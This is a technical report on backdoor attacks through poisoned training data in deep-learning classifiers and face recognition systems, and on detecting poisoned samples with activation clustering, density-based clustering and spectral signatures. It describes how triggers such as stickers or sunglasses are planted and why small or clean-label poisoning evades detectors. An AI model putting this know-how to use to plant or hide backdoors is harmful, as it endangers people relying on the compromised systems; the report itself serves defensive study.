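# Backdoor defences for deep learning: finding poisoned training samples without losing clean data, and the case of biometric systems

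## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor, and how defences are scored

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned during training, that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model works normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping altered samples into the training data. Much of the research on defences is about finding those samples without throwing out too much good data.

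In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face recognition model. To a training set of about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, they added 57 photographs of assorted faces with the same pair of purple sunglasses pasted on, all labelled as one person in the set. After ordinary training, the model identified around 90% of faces wearing those sunglasses as that person, while other glasses had no effect. Its accuracy on faces without the sunglasses was between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained on clean data.

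Normal training is enough to produce this result. A network learns by small corrections, and the samples it gets wrong produce the largest ones. A photograph of Anna in purple sunglasses, labelled as Ben, is such a sample because the face is Anna's. The faces in the 57 photographs differ, but all of them wear the sunglasses, which appear in hardly any other photograph in the set. Linking the sunglasses to Ben is therefore the easiest way to fit all 57 at once. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) state in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that poisoned inputs must be hard to classify without the trigger, or the model is likely to ignore the trigger.

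The attack goes back to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They first attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs it fell. They then trained models that classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A user who tests such a model on clean images sees nothing unusual. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), points out that older poisoning attacks instead aim to lower a model's overall accuracy, which an ordinary test can show.

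### The poisoned training set

Write the clean training set as $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input and its label. The attacker has a trigger function $T$, which takes an input and returns it with the trigger added, and a target class $t$. In the notation of Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, the attacker controls a small set $J$ of the samples, and the poisoned training set consists of the pairs

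$$(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i) = \begin{cases} (T(x_i),\ L(x_i, y_i)) & \text{if } i \in J \\ (x_i,\ y_i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the attacker's rule for labels. In the simplest attack it always returns $t$, but an attacker can leave some triggered samples under their true labels, which matters a good deal for detection. Attackers can also add new samples instead of altering existing ones, which makes the training set larger. In either case, the attack succeeds if the trained model $F$ gives $F(T(x)) = t$ for most inputs $x$ from other classes and is about as accurate on clean inputs as a model trained without the poison.

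In the sunglasses example, 57 labels are wrong. This is dirty-label poisoning (also called "corrupted-label"), and anyone looking through the target person's photographs would notice it. A simple program can also detect some of it. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas 300 chosen at random would have included fewer than one on average. Removing those 300 would still have left about 80 poisoned images in the set.

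Clean-label poisoning removes that clue because every altered sample keeps a label that looks right, but it is also harder to carry out. When Turner and colleagues only added a trigger to images that already belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, only one class passed a 50% success rate. A model that can already recognise the images does not need to rely on the trigger to classify them. Effective clean-label attacks therefore first make each image slightly harder for a model to recognise, while keeping it recognisable to a person. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) ranks such samples among the most troublesome threats because they lie on or near the legitimate data, and label checks and basic statistical filters miss them.

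The reported percentage of poison in a training set depends on the denominator. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one class, the poisoning rate, meaning the share of the whole training set, is about 1%. The share within the target class is 500 out of 5,500, or about 9%. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this set-up but reports 10%, because it divides by the 5,000 clean images. The same attack can therefore be reported as 1%, 9% or 10% poison, so comparing defences across papers requires checking which ratio each one uses. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses separate symbols for the share of the whole training set and the share of the target class.

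Many detectors examine the data one class at a time, and for them the poisoned share of a class matters more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. The 57 sunglasses photographs made up less than 0.01% of the face collection. But the average person in that collection had only about 470 photographs, so adding 57 to that person's class would make them roughly a tenth of it.

### What the attacker and the defender control

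This report assumes that the attacker can insert or alter a small part of the training set and later show the trained model an input containing the trigger, but cannot tamper with the training procedure or the finished model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls these two abilities "training data control" and "testing data control", and classifies clean-label attacks under a "label limit", meaning that the attacker does not choose the labels. This threat model is realistic because developers collect images from the web and pay crowdworkers to label them, and an insider on a data collection team could add a few dozen photographs.

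Studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In the sunglasses study, the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Tran and colleagues set a harder test for defences by assuming that the attacker can access the training data and knows the architecture and training algorithm.

The defender has the full training set, can inspect it, and can train and retrain the model, but does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether any of the data is poisoned. Some defences also assume a small set of trusted samples. Others do not, and for face recognition, *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender has no verified clean data.

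In *BadNets*, by contrast, the attacker is an outside company that trains the network for a user and returns it finished. The user may never see the poisoned samples and so cannot filter them, and the attacker can also change the training procedure or the weights.

### Why detectors work on representations

A deep network computes its answer in layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones respond to features that help tell the classes apart. The representation of an input is the vector of numbers the network computes for it in a later layer, often the last one before the output. Qi and colleagues write the network as $F = l \circ f$, where $f(x)$ is the representation and $l$ is a linear step that turns it into a label.

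A simpler defence, which needs no training, looks for outliers in the raw pixels. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested it on the face data by computing the average image and marking for removal the 5% of photographs furthest from it. The filter caught none of the poisoned photographs in the two attacks they tested, and it would have discarded about 30,000 clean ones. Photographs of faces differ so much in their pixels that a pair of glasses does not stand out.

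Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits and used a clustering program to split each class in two. On raw pixels, the split correctly sorted 58.6% of images into clean and poisoned. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 15.8%. On the last hidden layer of the trained network, the same procedure reached an F1 of 99.96%. When a third of each class was poisoned, the F1 on raw pixels rose to 86.4%, but few attackers need to poison that much.

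Their explanation is that a poisoned sample and a clean one get the same label for different reasons. The network recognises a clean "speed limit" sign by its speed-limit features. It assigns a poisoned stop sign to that class because of the trigger, although the representation still contains the features of a stop sign. Training also strengthens features that predict the label well, and a trigger predicts it almost perfectly. Gu and colleagues had already seen traces of this in one of their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the sticker was present. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, the representations of poisoned samples align more closely with one another than with those of clean samples in the same class.

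All of this assumes latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean samples of one class form separate groups in the representation. Qi and colleagues confirmed that this assumption held for a wide range of attacks, then designed attacks for which it fails.

### Scoring a defence

Each sample that a detector checks for poisoning has one of four outcomes. A poisoned sample is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if the detector misses it. A clean sample is a false positive (FP) if flagged and a true negative (TN) if not.

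| Measure | What it tells | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of poisoned samples that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of clean samples that the detector flags by mistake | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision | share of flagged samples that are in fact poisoned | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class | Pr[F(T(x)) = t, given y ≠ t] |
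| Clean accuracy | share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right | Pr[F(x) = y] |

TPR, FPR and precision measure the detector's performance, while ASR and clean accuracy measure a model's. For a defence, the relevant model is the one retrained on the samples the detector did not remove.

A high TPR is informative only alongside the FPR, because a detector that flags the entire training set also has a TPR of 100%. Poisoned samples are rare, so even at a low FPR, the clean samples flagged by mistake can far outnumber the poisoned ones, which makes precision low.

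TPR also does not determine whether the backdoor survives. In one run by Tran and colleagues, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, a TPR of 77%, yet retraining still reduced the ASR from 74.2% to 2.0%. The entire attack on the face collection used the same number of poisoned photographs, 57. How much leftover poison is harmless depends on the data and the trigger, and can only be found by retraining and measuring the ASR.

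ASR should be compared with a baseline, because a model without a backdoor also makes mistakes. For one attack aimed at the class "cat", Tran and colleagues found that a network trained on clean data classified 8.0% of the triggered test images as cats. An ASR of 8.3% after cleaning was therefore about as good as a defence could achieve.

Data utility is how useful the training data remains after a defence has been applied, measured by the clean samples kept and by accuracy after retraining, both overall and for each class. Guo and colleagues call for "harmless removal", which means an ASR close to zero with clean accuracy roughly unchanged. Overall accuracy can change little even when one class is badly affected. In one of the *BadNets* traffic-sign models, the attack itself lowered average clean accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, from 90.0% to 89.3%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs,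 the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. With more classes, each one has less effect on the average. If a filter deleted so many photographs of one person that the model never recognised them again, average accuracy over 1,283 equally weighted people would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Identification and verification

Biometric systems recognise people by physical or behavioural traits, such as their face, voice, or way of walking or typing. During enrolment, the system records one or more samples from a person and stores a template, which is now usually a representation computed by a neural network. Later, the system computes a representation of a new sample, compares it with the template, and accepts the match if their similarity passes a threshold.

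Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks whether the face in front of it belongs to its owner. Identification is one-to-many, as when a door camera searches a database of employees for whoever is standing there. Wahida and colleagues treat identification as the more complex setting. It is also closer to the classification experiments above, since each enrolled person is a class.

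The false match rate is how often such a system accepts the wrong person, and the false non-match rate is how often it rejects the right one. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. False matches are more likely in identification because every search makes many comparisons. With a false match rate $m$ per comparison and $N$ enrolled people, the chance of at least one false match in a search is $1 - (1 - m)^N$ if the errors are independent. Even with only one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a system with 1,283 people enrolled would produce a false match in about 1.3% of searches by people who aren't enrolled.

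The usual false match rate does not include the false matches an attacker can cause through a backdoor, because testers measure it with ordinary impostors who do not carry the trigger. They therefore have to measure the attack success rate (ASR) separately. A defence that removes too much clean data tends to raise the false non-match rate, because the system rejects people after the filter has removed some of their photographs. Wearable triggers such as glasses make this worse, because honest users wear them too.

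### Where a defence can act

Defenders can intervene on the training data, during training, on the finished model, or on the inputs the model receives in use. Filtering the training data is the approach that tries to identify the poisoned samples, and it removes some clean samples along with them. A defender can instead keep all the data and change the training so that the model is less likely to learn the trigger. Defenders can also repair a finished model by pruning neurons or training it further on clean data, though this may reduce its accuracy. Gao and colleagues distinguish "blind" removal, which a defender applies without checking for a backdoor, from removal after an inspection has found one, and they consider the latter usually more efficient.

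Screening incoming inputs leaves the backdoor in place and tries to block inputs that contain the trigger. It has to be fast, and each false alarm affects a real user. (Guo and colleagues call this the "data level" and filtering training samples the "training dataset level", terms that are easy to confuse.) A defender can also act at more than one point. Wahida and colleagues run the same check on the training images and on incoming faces, and try to repair the images it flags instead of discarding them.

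## Activation clustering

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, identifies poisoned samples by how their representations differ from those of clean samples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, letting it learn any backdoor, and then uses the network's representations to search the same data for poison. The method needs no trusted samples. It became a standard baseline for later detectors, so other researchers have tested it extensively and its weaknesses are well known.

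### Splitting each class in two

After training, the defender runs every training sample through the network, keeps the output of the last hidden layer and groups these vectors by class. On handwritten digits, using the last hidden layer alone gave better results than combining it with earlier layers.

A representation can contain thousands of numbers, and in so many dimensions near points become hard to distinguish from far ones. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each vector to ten numbers using independent component analysis, a method for finding directions along which the data vary independently. Six or fourteen numbers worked about equally well.

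A standard algorithm, 2-means, then splits each class into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns every sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes. In the notation of *SCRUB-FL*, it looks for clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$, with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\ \sum_{a_j \in C_k} \lVert a_j - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

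The defender hopes that one cluster will contain the poisoned samples. A poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" still has stop-sign features in its representation, and the network must separate stop signs from speed-limit signs to classify clean images correctly. Training does not require it to separate speed-limit signs from one another. The gap between poisoned and clean samples should therefore be wider than any gap within the clean samples.

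### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

The 2-means algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a class without any poisoned samples, so the defender needs a way to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues propose three methods for making this decision.

The test that takes the least computation compares the clusters' relative sizes. If 2-means separates the poison cleanly, the smaller cluster's share of the class equals the poisoned share, whereas a clean class tends to split more evenly. A defender who assumes that an attacker can poison at most, for example, 20% of a class flags any cluster below that size. The test's weakness is that the defender has to guess this limit.

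The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For sample $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

and the class's score is the average over all its samples. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters. If samples lie on average 9 units from their own cluster and 10 from the other, the score is 0.1, which describes one cloud cut in half. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, and then removing the smaller cluster. *FL-PBM* (2026), a defence for models that several parties train together, still splits each class in two and checks the split with this score.

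Exclusionary reclassification costs the most. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model without it, and has that model classify the removed samples. Clean samples should mostly get their own label back. Poisoned ones should mostly go to the class they came from, because the new model has not learned the trigger. The score is the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{label}}}{n_{\text{other}}},$$

where $n_{\text{label}}$ counts the removed samples that the new model assigns to their given label, and $n_{\text{other}}$ counts those it assigns to the most common other class. By default, a ratio below one means poison, and the most common other class is then the likely source. The test presupposes wrong labels. A clean-label sample really does show the class on its label, so the new model would tend to confirm it.

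### The original experiments

For the digit experiment, Chen and colleagues put a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner of some images and labelled each as the next digit up, with nines becoming zeros. All ten classes therefore contained poisoned images, which in each class came from one other digit. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's representations correctly classified 99.97% of images as clean or poisoned. Clustering raw pixels scored 58.6%, below the 90% that calling every image clean would have scored. Results on representations were almost the same when 15% or 33% of each class was poisoned.

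The next test used road signs cut from dashcam video (the LISA collection) and sorted into five broad classes. Some stop signs had an image of a sticky note added and were labelled "speed limit". Clustering separated poisoned from clean samples with 100% accuracy at poisoned shares of 15% and 33%. It was also 100% accurate on film reviews, where positive reviews ending in a nonsense word made up 10% of the "negative" class.

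A person can check such results quickly. For the reviews, a program that lists typical topics found the nonsense word in the smaller cluster alongside "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. For images, a mosaic of the cluster shows stop signs where there should be speed limit signs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, by Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), describes IBM's open-source version of the method, which includes a viewer for such mosaics.

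Chen and colleagues tested whether 2-means would split a varied class along its natural divisions and leave the poison mixed in. They merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes, and the F1 score was still 99.68%. A "warning" class containing many different road signs, poisoned with both stop and speed-limit signs, gave a perfect split. In the merged digit class, however, the network had not been trained to tell sevens from eights, which made the natural divisions unusually faint.

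A defender who knows which class the poisoned images came from can repair the model quickly. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their true labels and continued training on those images alone, instead of deleting them and starting again. This took 14 passes through the relabelled images, compared with 80 passes through the full data for retraining from scratch. In a model trained with 33% poison, the test error for each class on a mixture of clean and triggered images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

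The same paper already contains signs of trouble, which are easiest to see in the scores of the three tests on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version:

| Measure | Clean versions | Poisoned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 30% to 47% | 9% to 29% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Exclusionary reclassification ratio | 3.54 to 315.5 | 0 to 0.13 |

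Only the last test separates clean from poisoned classes by a wide margin. Two poisoned classes had silhouette scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and the second, the road-sign warning class, scored the same without poison. A threshold of 0.10 would have flagged three of the ten clean classes, while 0.15 would have missed three of the ten poisoned ones. Cluster sizes in clean and poisoned classes can also be close. The clean class of fours split 70/30 and the poisoned warning class split 71/29.

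Chen and colleagues therefore recommend exclusionary reclassification, but it requires retraining. Testing each person's smaller cluster separately would take 1,283 training runs for the face collection with 1,283 people. Most later studies tried one of the two tests that need less computation.

The poisoned share of a class was also high, between about 9% and 33%. In the road-sign experiment, the model did not learn the backdoor when the share was 10% or less, so the defence could not be tested at those levels, although other attacks succeed with far smaller shares.

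### Small poisoned shares

2-means minimises total squared distance, and when the poisoned group is small, it can often achieve a lower total by cutting the clean samples in half. A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $D$ the distance between the poisoned and clean averages, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the clean samples in the direction in which they vary most. Separating the poison lowers the squared distance per sample by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$. Halving a bell-shaped clean group lowers it by about $(1-\varepsilon)\,2\sigma^2/\pi$. The correct split wins only if

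$$\frac{D}{\sigma} > \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\varepsilon}}.$$

With 20% poison, the two averages must lie about 1.8 standard deviations apart. With 2.5%, they must be five standard deviations apart.

In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) measured the effect on handwritten digits. They used a small square as the trigger, took the poisoned samples from all digits other than the target, and counted only attacks with a success rate above 90%. They flagged clusters by relative size, using a threshold chosen on clean data. The table also gives the AUC, which summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

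| Poisoned share of the target class | Poisoned samples found (TPR) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 0.563 |
| 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.628 |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.757 |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.958 |
| 18.6% | 99.4% | 0.997 |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 0.997 |
| 35.9% | 0% | 0.998 |
| 55.0% | 0% | 0.001 |

The clustering itself fails in the top rows of the table. At a poison share of 35.9%, the clusters are almost perfect by AUC, but the smaller one is too large for the size rule to flag. At 55%, the poison is the majority, so a defender who removes the smaller cluster deletes the clean images. Against a clean-label version of the attack, the method found nothing at shares up to 13.4%.

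The result at 9.6% is far below the near-perfect result Chen and colleagues obtained at 10% on the same collection of digits. They used a different network, and their poison in each class came from one source digit, which probably made a tighter group than poison from nine. A detection rate for activation clustering is therefore specific to the attack and network as well as to the share of poisoned samples.

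### Classes that split without poison

Clean classes of digits form fairly uniform groups because the images are simple. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, checked whether this also holds for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They modelled each class as one or more bell-shaped groups and chose the number using a statistical criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. For digits, this gave one group per clean class and two per poisoned class. For CIFAR-10, with a single poisoned class, it gave 18 groups across the ten classes, so several clean classes must have had more than one.

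Their attack slightly changed one pixel in each of 1,000 photographs of planes and labelled them as birds, so about 17% of the bird class was poisoned. To favour activation clustering, they applied it only to the bird class and always removed the cluster with more poison in it, as if one of the three tests had worked perfectly. It found between 62% and 85% of the poison, depending on how strongly the pixel was changed. With one of the strongest triggers, it also removed 1,800 of the 5,000 clean bird photographs, or 36%. The false positive rate was only 3.6% because it was calculated across all classes. Exclusionary reclassification could not have prevented the loss of clean photographs, because the clusters were mixed. In a low-dimensional projection, the poisoned samples were close together but surrounded by clean ones.

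Cluster impurity, by the same authors, also lets the number of groups vary but adds a test based on blurring. The defender blurs every training image slightly and has the network classify both versions. Blurring tends to destroy a small trigger, so the network classifies a poisoned plane labelled "bird" as a plane again, while it still classifies most clean birds as birds. If the classification changes for more than 10% of the images in a group, the defender removes the whole group. On the one-pixel attack, this method found at least 96% of the poisoned images and removed no more than 5% of the clean images in any class.

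However, cluster impurity works only under narrow conditions. When Guo and colleagues used a smooth brightness gradient as the trigger, which survives blurring, the method found none of the poisoned digits. Its success also depends on the network. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, ran 18 attacks on CIFAR-10. For a wide network, whose representations have more dimensions, the statistical criterion chose a single group for the poisoned class every time, so cluster impurity had no separate group to remove and detected nothing.

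Activation clustering was just as sensitive to the network. In one of these attacks, 500 car images with a faint chessboard pattern were labelled "truck". On the wide network, activation clustering found 88.4% of them and removed no clean trucks. On a more compact network of nearly equal accuracy, it found 30.6% and removed 45.0% of the clean trucks. Silhouette scores also varied between networks. To avoid false alarms on clean data, Xiang and colleagues had to set the silhouette threshold at 0.52 for the wide network, 0.29 for the compact one, and 0.23 and 0.24 for two other designs, all well above the suggested range. A defender without a clean dataset cannot tune the threshold this way.

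In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the suggested range on 20 ImageNet classes of everyday objects and 43 classes of German traffic signs. In the object experiments, the target class contained 800 clean images and 400 poisoned ones. At a threshold of 0.10, the silhouette test flagged about half of the poisoned object classes, but also 38% to 40% of the clean ones. On traffic signs, it flagged 77% to 100% of the poisoned classes and around 60% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to 0.15 removed most of the false alarms on objects, but also nearly all of the detections. On traffic signs, the higher threshold flagged about 19% of clean classes and only 3.3% of poisoned ones. Clean and poisoned classes both scored between roughly 0.08 and 0.14.

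Two of the three attacks Wang and colleagues tested are designed to make poisoned and clean representations similar, but the ordinary dirty-label attack gave much the same result. When they specified which class was poisoned, the method found 71% to 83% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 7% to 17% of the clean ones. The clusters therefore contained useful information that the silhouette score did not capture.

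All four studies propose a competing detector, which gives the researchers some reason to show activation clustering at its worst. None of them ran the full method with exclusionary reclassification. But the losses Miller and colleagues measured under ideal conditions do not depend on the choice of test.

### Density-based clustering and centroid analysis

Guo and colleagues replace both halves of the method in a defence they call CCA-UD. They first reduce each representation to two dimensions, then cluster the results with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions without having their number set in advance. A sample is a core point if at least 20 samples, including itself, lie within a set distance of it. Core points within that distance of one another form a cluster together with their neighbours. A small, dense group of poisoned samples can therefore form its own cluster next to a much larger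 clean one, and a varied clean class can split into any number of clusters. CCA-UD immediately labels samples outside every dense region as poisoned.

The second half tests what each cluster does to the model's answers. It requires a small set of trusted samples from every class. As before, $f(x)$ is the representation of $x$ and $l$ the final step that gives the label. For a cluster $C$ in class $i$, with trusted samples $V_i$ of that class, the defender computes the difference between the two averages,

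$$\beta = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in C} f(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in V_i} f(x),$$

and adds it to the representations of trusted samples from all other classes. The score is the share of them that the network now assigns to class $i$:

$$\mathrm{MR} = \Pr\big[\, l(\max\{0,\, f(x) + \beta\}) = i \,\big], \quad x \in V \setminus V_i .$$

In a poisoned cluster, subtracting the ordinary features of the class leaves mainly the trigger's features, and adding these to a clean sample should activate the backdoor. In a clean cluster, the difference reflects variation within the class, such as a different pose, and adding it should change few of the model's predictions. The test does not rely on wrong labels or cluster size, so it can also work for clean-label attacks and for classes in which most samples are poisoned.

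On the digit attack in the table above, CCA-UD found 90.8% of the poisoned samples at a poisoning share of 2.5%, 98.9% at 5%, and at least 99.9% from 9.6% upwards, including at 55%. Guo and colleagues had set the threshold to give a false positive rate of about 5%, and the rate stayed near that level throughout.

They also tried it on faces, using the 12 people with the most images in a collection of YouTube videos. It found 98.8% of the poisoned images and removed almost no clean ones. However, each of those people had more than 2,600 images, and few face collections have that many per person. With the number of neighbours set to 20, a person with fewer than 20 photographs would have no core points, so the method would mark all of that person's photographs as poisoned.

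### A size guard and a second opinion

A simpler repair keeps 2-means and tries to limit its false alarms. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) adds two rules for medical images. A size guard flags the smaller cluster only if it makes up at most 35% of its class. An optional agreement rule then keeps a sample flagged only if it is also in the top 10% of its class on a spectral score, which measures how far the sample lies along the direction in which the class varies most.

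On 4,708 chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", clustering with the guard found on average at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set. It raised no false alarms in five runs on clean data.

The agreement rule made things worse in the one run for which Tamang reports its recall. Clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm, but requiring agreement cut that to 145, or 61.7%. The rule could not have flagged more than 145 images, however good the spectral score, because the cut-off was the top 10% of the target class, which held 1,449 images including the poison. *SCRUB-FL* combines the same two detectors but treats a sample as suspicious if either one flags it, which protects recall but lets in the false alarms of both.

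On CIFAR-10, clustering found 91.6% of the poison at a poisoning rate of 1% and 96.0% at 5%. At 10% it flagged nothing in any of the five runs, although the attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered test images. The guard caused this failure. At that rate, 5,000 images from other classes had joined the 5,000 already in the target class, so half of that class was poisoned. Separating the poisoned images perfectly from the clean ones would have produced two equal clusters, both above the guard's limit.

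The guard also failed to prevent false alarms on clean photographs. Three of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 flagged nothing, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images (3.5% and 3.0%). Tamang found no explanation. A single clean class may have split unevenly in each of these runs, since the counts are about 35% and 30% of a 5,000-image class. Chen and colleagues had seen clean classes of digits split 70/30. Lowering the guard to 25% would prevent such alarms, but it would also miss the attack at a 5% poisoning rate, where a third of the target class is poisoned.

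## Spectral signatures and robust covariance

Activation clustering splits each class in two and then requires a test of whether either half is poisoned. Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not need this test. It ranks the samples in each class by their distance from the class average along one direction, then removes a fixed number of the farthest samples. Like activation clustering, it needs no trusted samples, but it removes data from every class, even those without poison.

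### Scoring samples along one direction

As in activation clustering, the defender works with the representations of one class at a time, and first subtracts their average from each. The centred representations form a cloud of points around zero, usually longer in some directions than in others. Projecting every point onto a direction gives one number per point, and the sum of the squares of these numbers measures the cloud's length in that direction. The direction with the largest sum is the cloud's long axis. It is also the top right singular vector, $v$, of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations, and the square root of the sum is the matrix's top singular value. Principal component analysis finds the same direction.

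Each sample's score is its squared position along that axis. With $f(x_i)$ for the representation of sample $i$ and $\bar f$ for the class average,

$$\tau_i = \big((f(x_i) - \bar f)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender assumes $p$ samples are poisoned, removes the $1.5p$ highest-scoring samples from each class, and retrains the network from scratch. The extra $0.5p$ allows for clean samples that score as high as poisoned ones.

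The long axis should point towards the poison because the gap between the clean and poisoned averages adds variance in that direction. Suppose that 10% of a class is poisoned and that the two averages lie 10 units apart. The gap then adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 10^2 = 9$ to the variance along the line joining them. If the clean samples have a variance of at most 4 in any direction, that line has the greatest variance, and $v$ lies close to it. The class average is 1 unit from the clean average and 9 units from the poisoned one, so a typical poisoned sample scores about $9^2 = 81$, while a typical clean sample scores only a few points.

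Simpler statistics did not work as well. Poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily when Tran and colleagues compared their representations by length or by position along a random direction. Scoring raw pixels also failed, even after the team turned off the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger during training.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the scores separate the groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, below one half, and let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ be the clean and poisoned averages. Let $\sigma^2$ be a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

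$$\lVert \mu_p - \mu_c \rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

If it holds, fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples score above some threshold, and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples score below it. This is weaker than perfect separation. In a class with 10% poison, almost 10% of the clean samples could still score above the threshold, nearly as many as there are poisoned samples.

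The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class, a matrix that records its variance in every direction. Writing $\Delta = \mu_p - \mu_c$, and $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ for the covariances of the two groups, it is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The last term is the variance due to the gap between the averages. Under the condition, it contributes more than $3\sigma^2$ along $\Delta$, while the spread within the groups contributes at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The direction of greatest variance must therefore lie near $\Delta$, and algebra shows that projecting onto it preserves at least two thirds of the squared distance between the averages.

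The rest of the argument uses Chebyshev's inequality: at most a share $\sigma^2/t^2$ of any group lies further than $t$ from its average in a given direction. Setting $t = \sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ limits that share to at most $\varepsilon$. Rarer poison requires a higher threshold, because even a small fraction of the clean samples would otherwise outnumber the poisoned ones.

Taking square roots gives the required distance in standard deviations:

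| Poisoned share of the class | Required distance between the averages |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at much smaller distances. Chebyshev's inequality applies to every distribution, however irregular, so at a 1% share it puts the threshold 10 standard deviations from the average. In bell-shaped data, only 1% of samples lie more than 2.6 standard deviations away. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, and their finite-sample version uses 10 instead of 6.

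The statistics reported for two attacks allow a rough check of the condition. Adding poisoned planes moved the average of the bird class by 6.2 units, and adding poisoned cars moved that of the cat class by 7.3. If each attack used 500 images, as in the paper's plots, the poison made up one eleventh of the class, so the average of the poisoned images was eleven times that distance from the clean average, or about 68 units for birds and 81 for cats. The singular values imply a largest standard deviation of about 17 for clean birds and 14 for clean cats. The clean and poisoned averages were therefore only 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations apart, less than the 8.1 the condition requires. The poison still raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613 for birds and from 1,017 to 1,884 for cats, while the second singular value rose much less.

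However, the dependence on the poisoned share is real. It has the same form, $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, as in the previous section's 2-means calculation, and for a similar reason: a small group adds little to the total variance, no matter how far away it lies.

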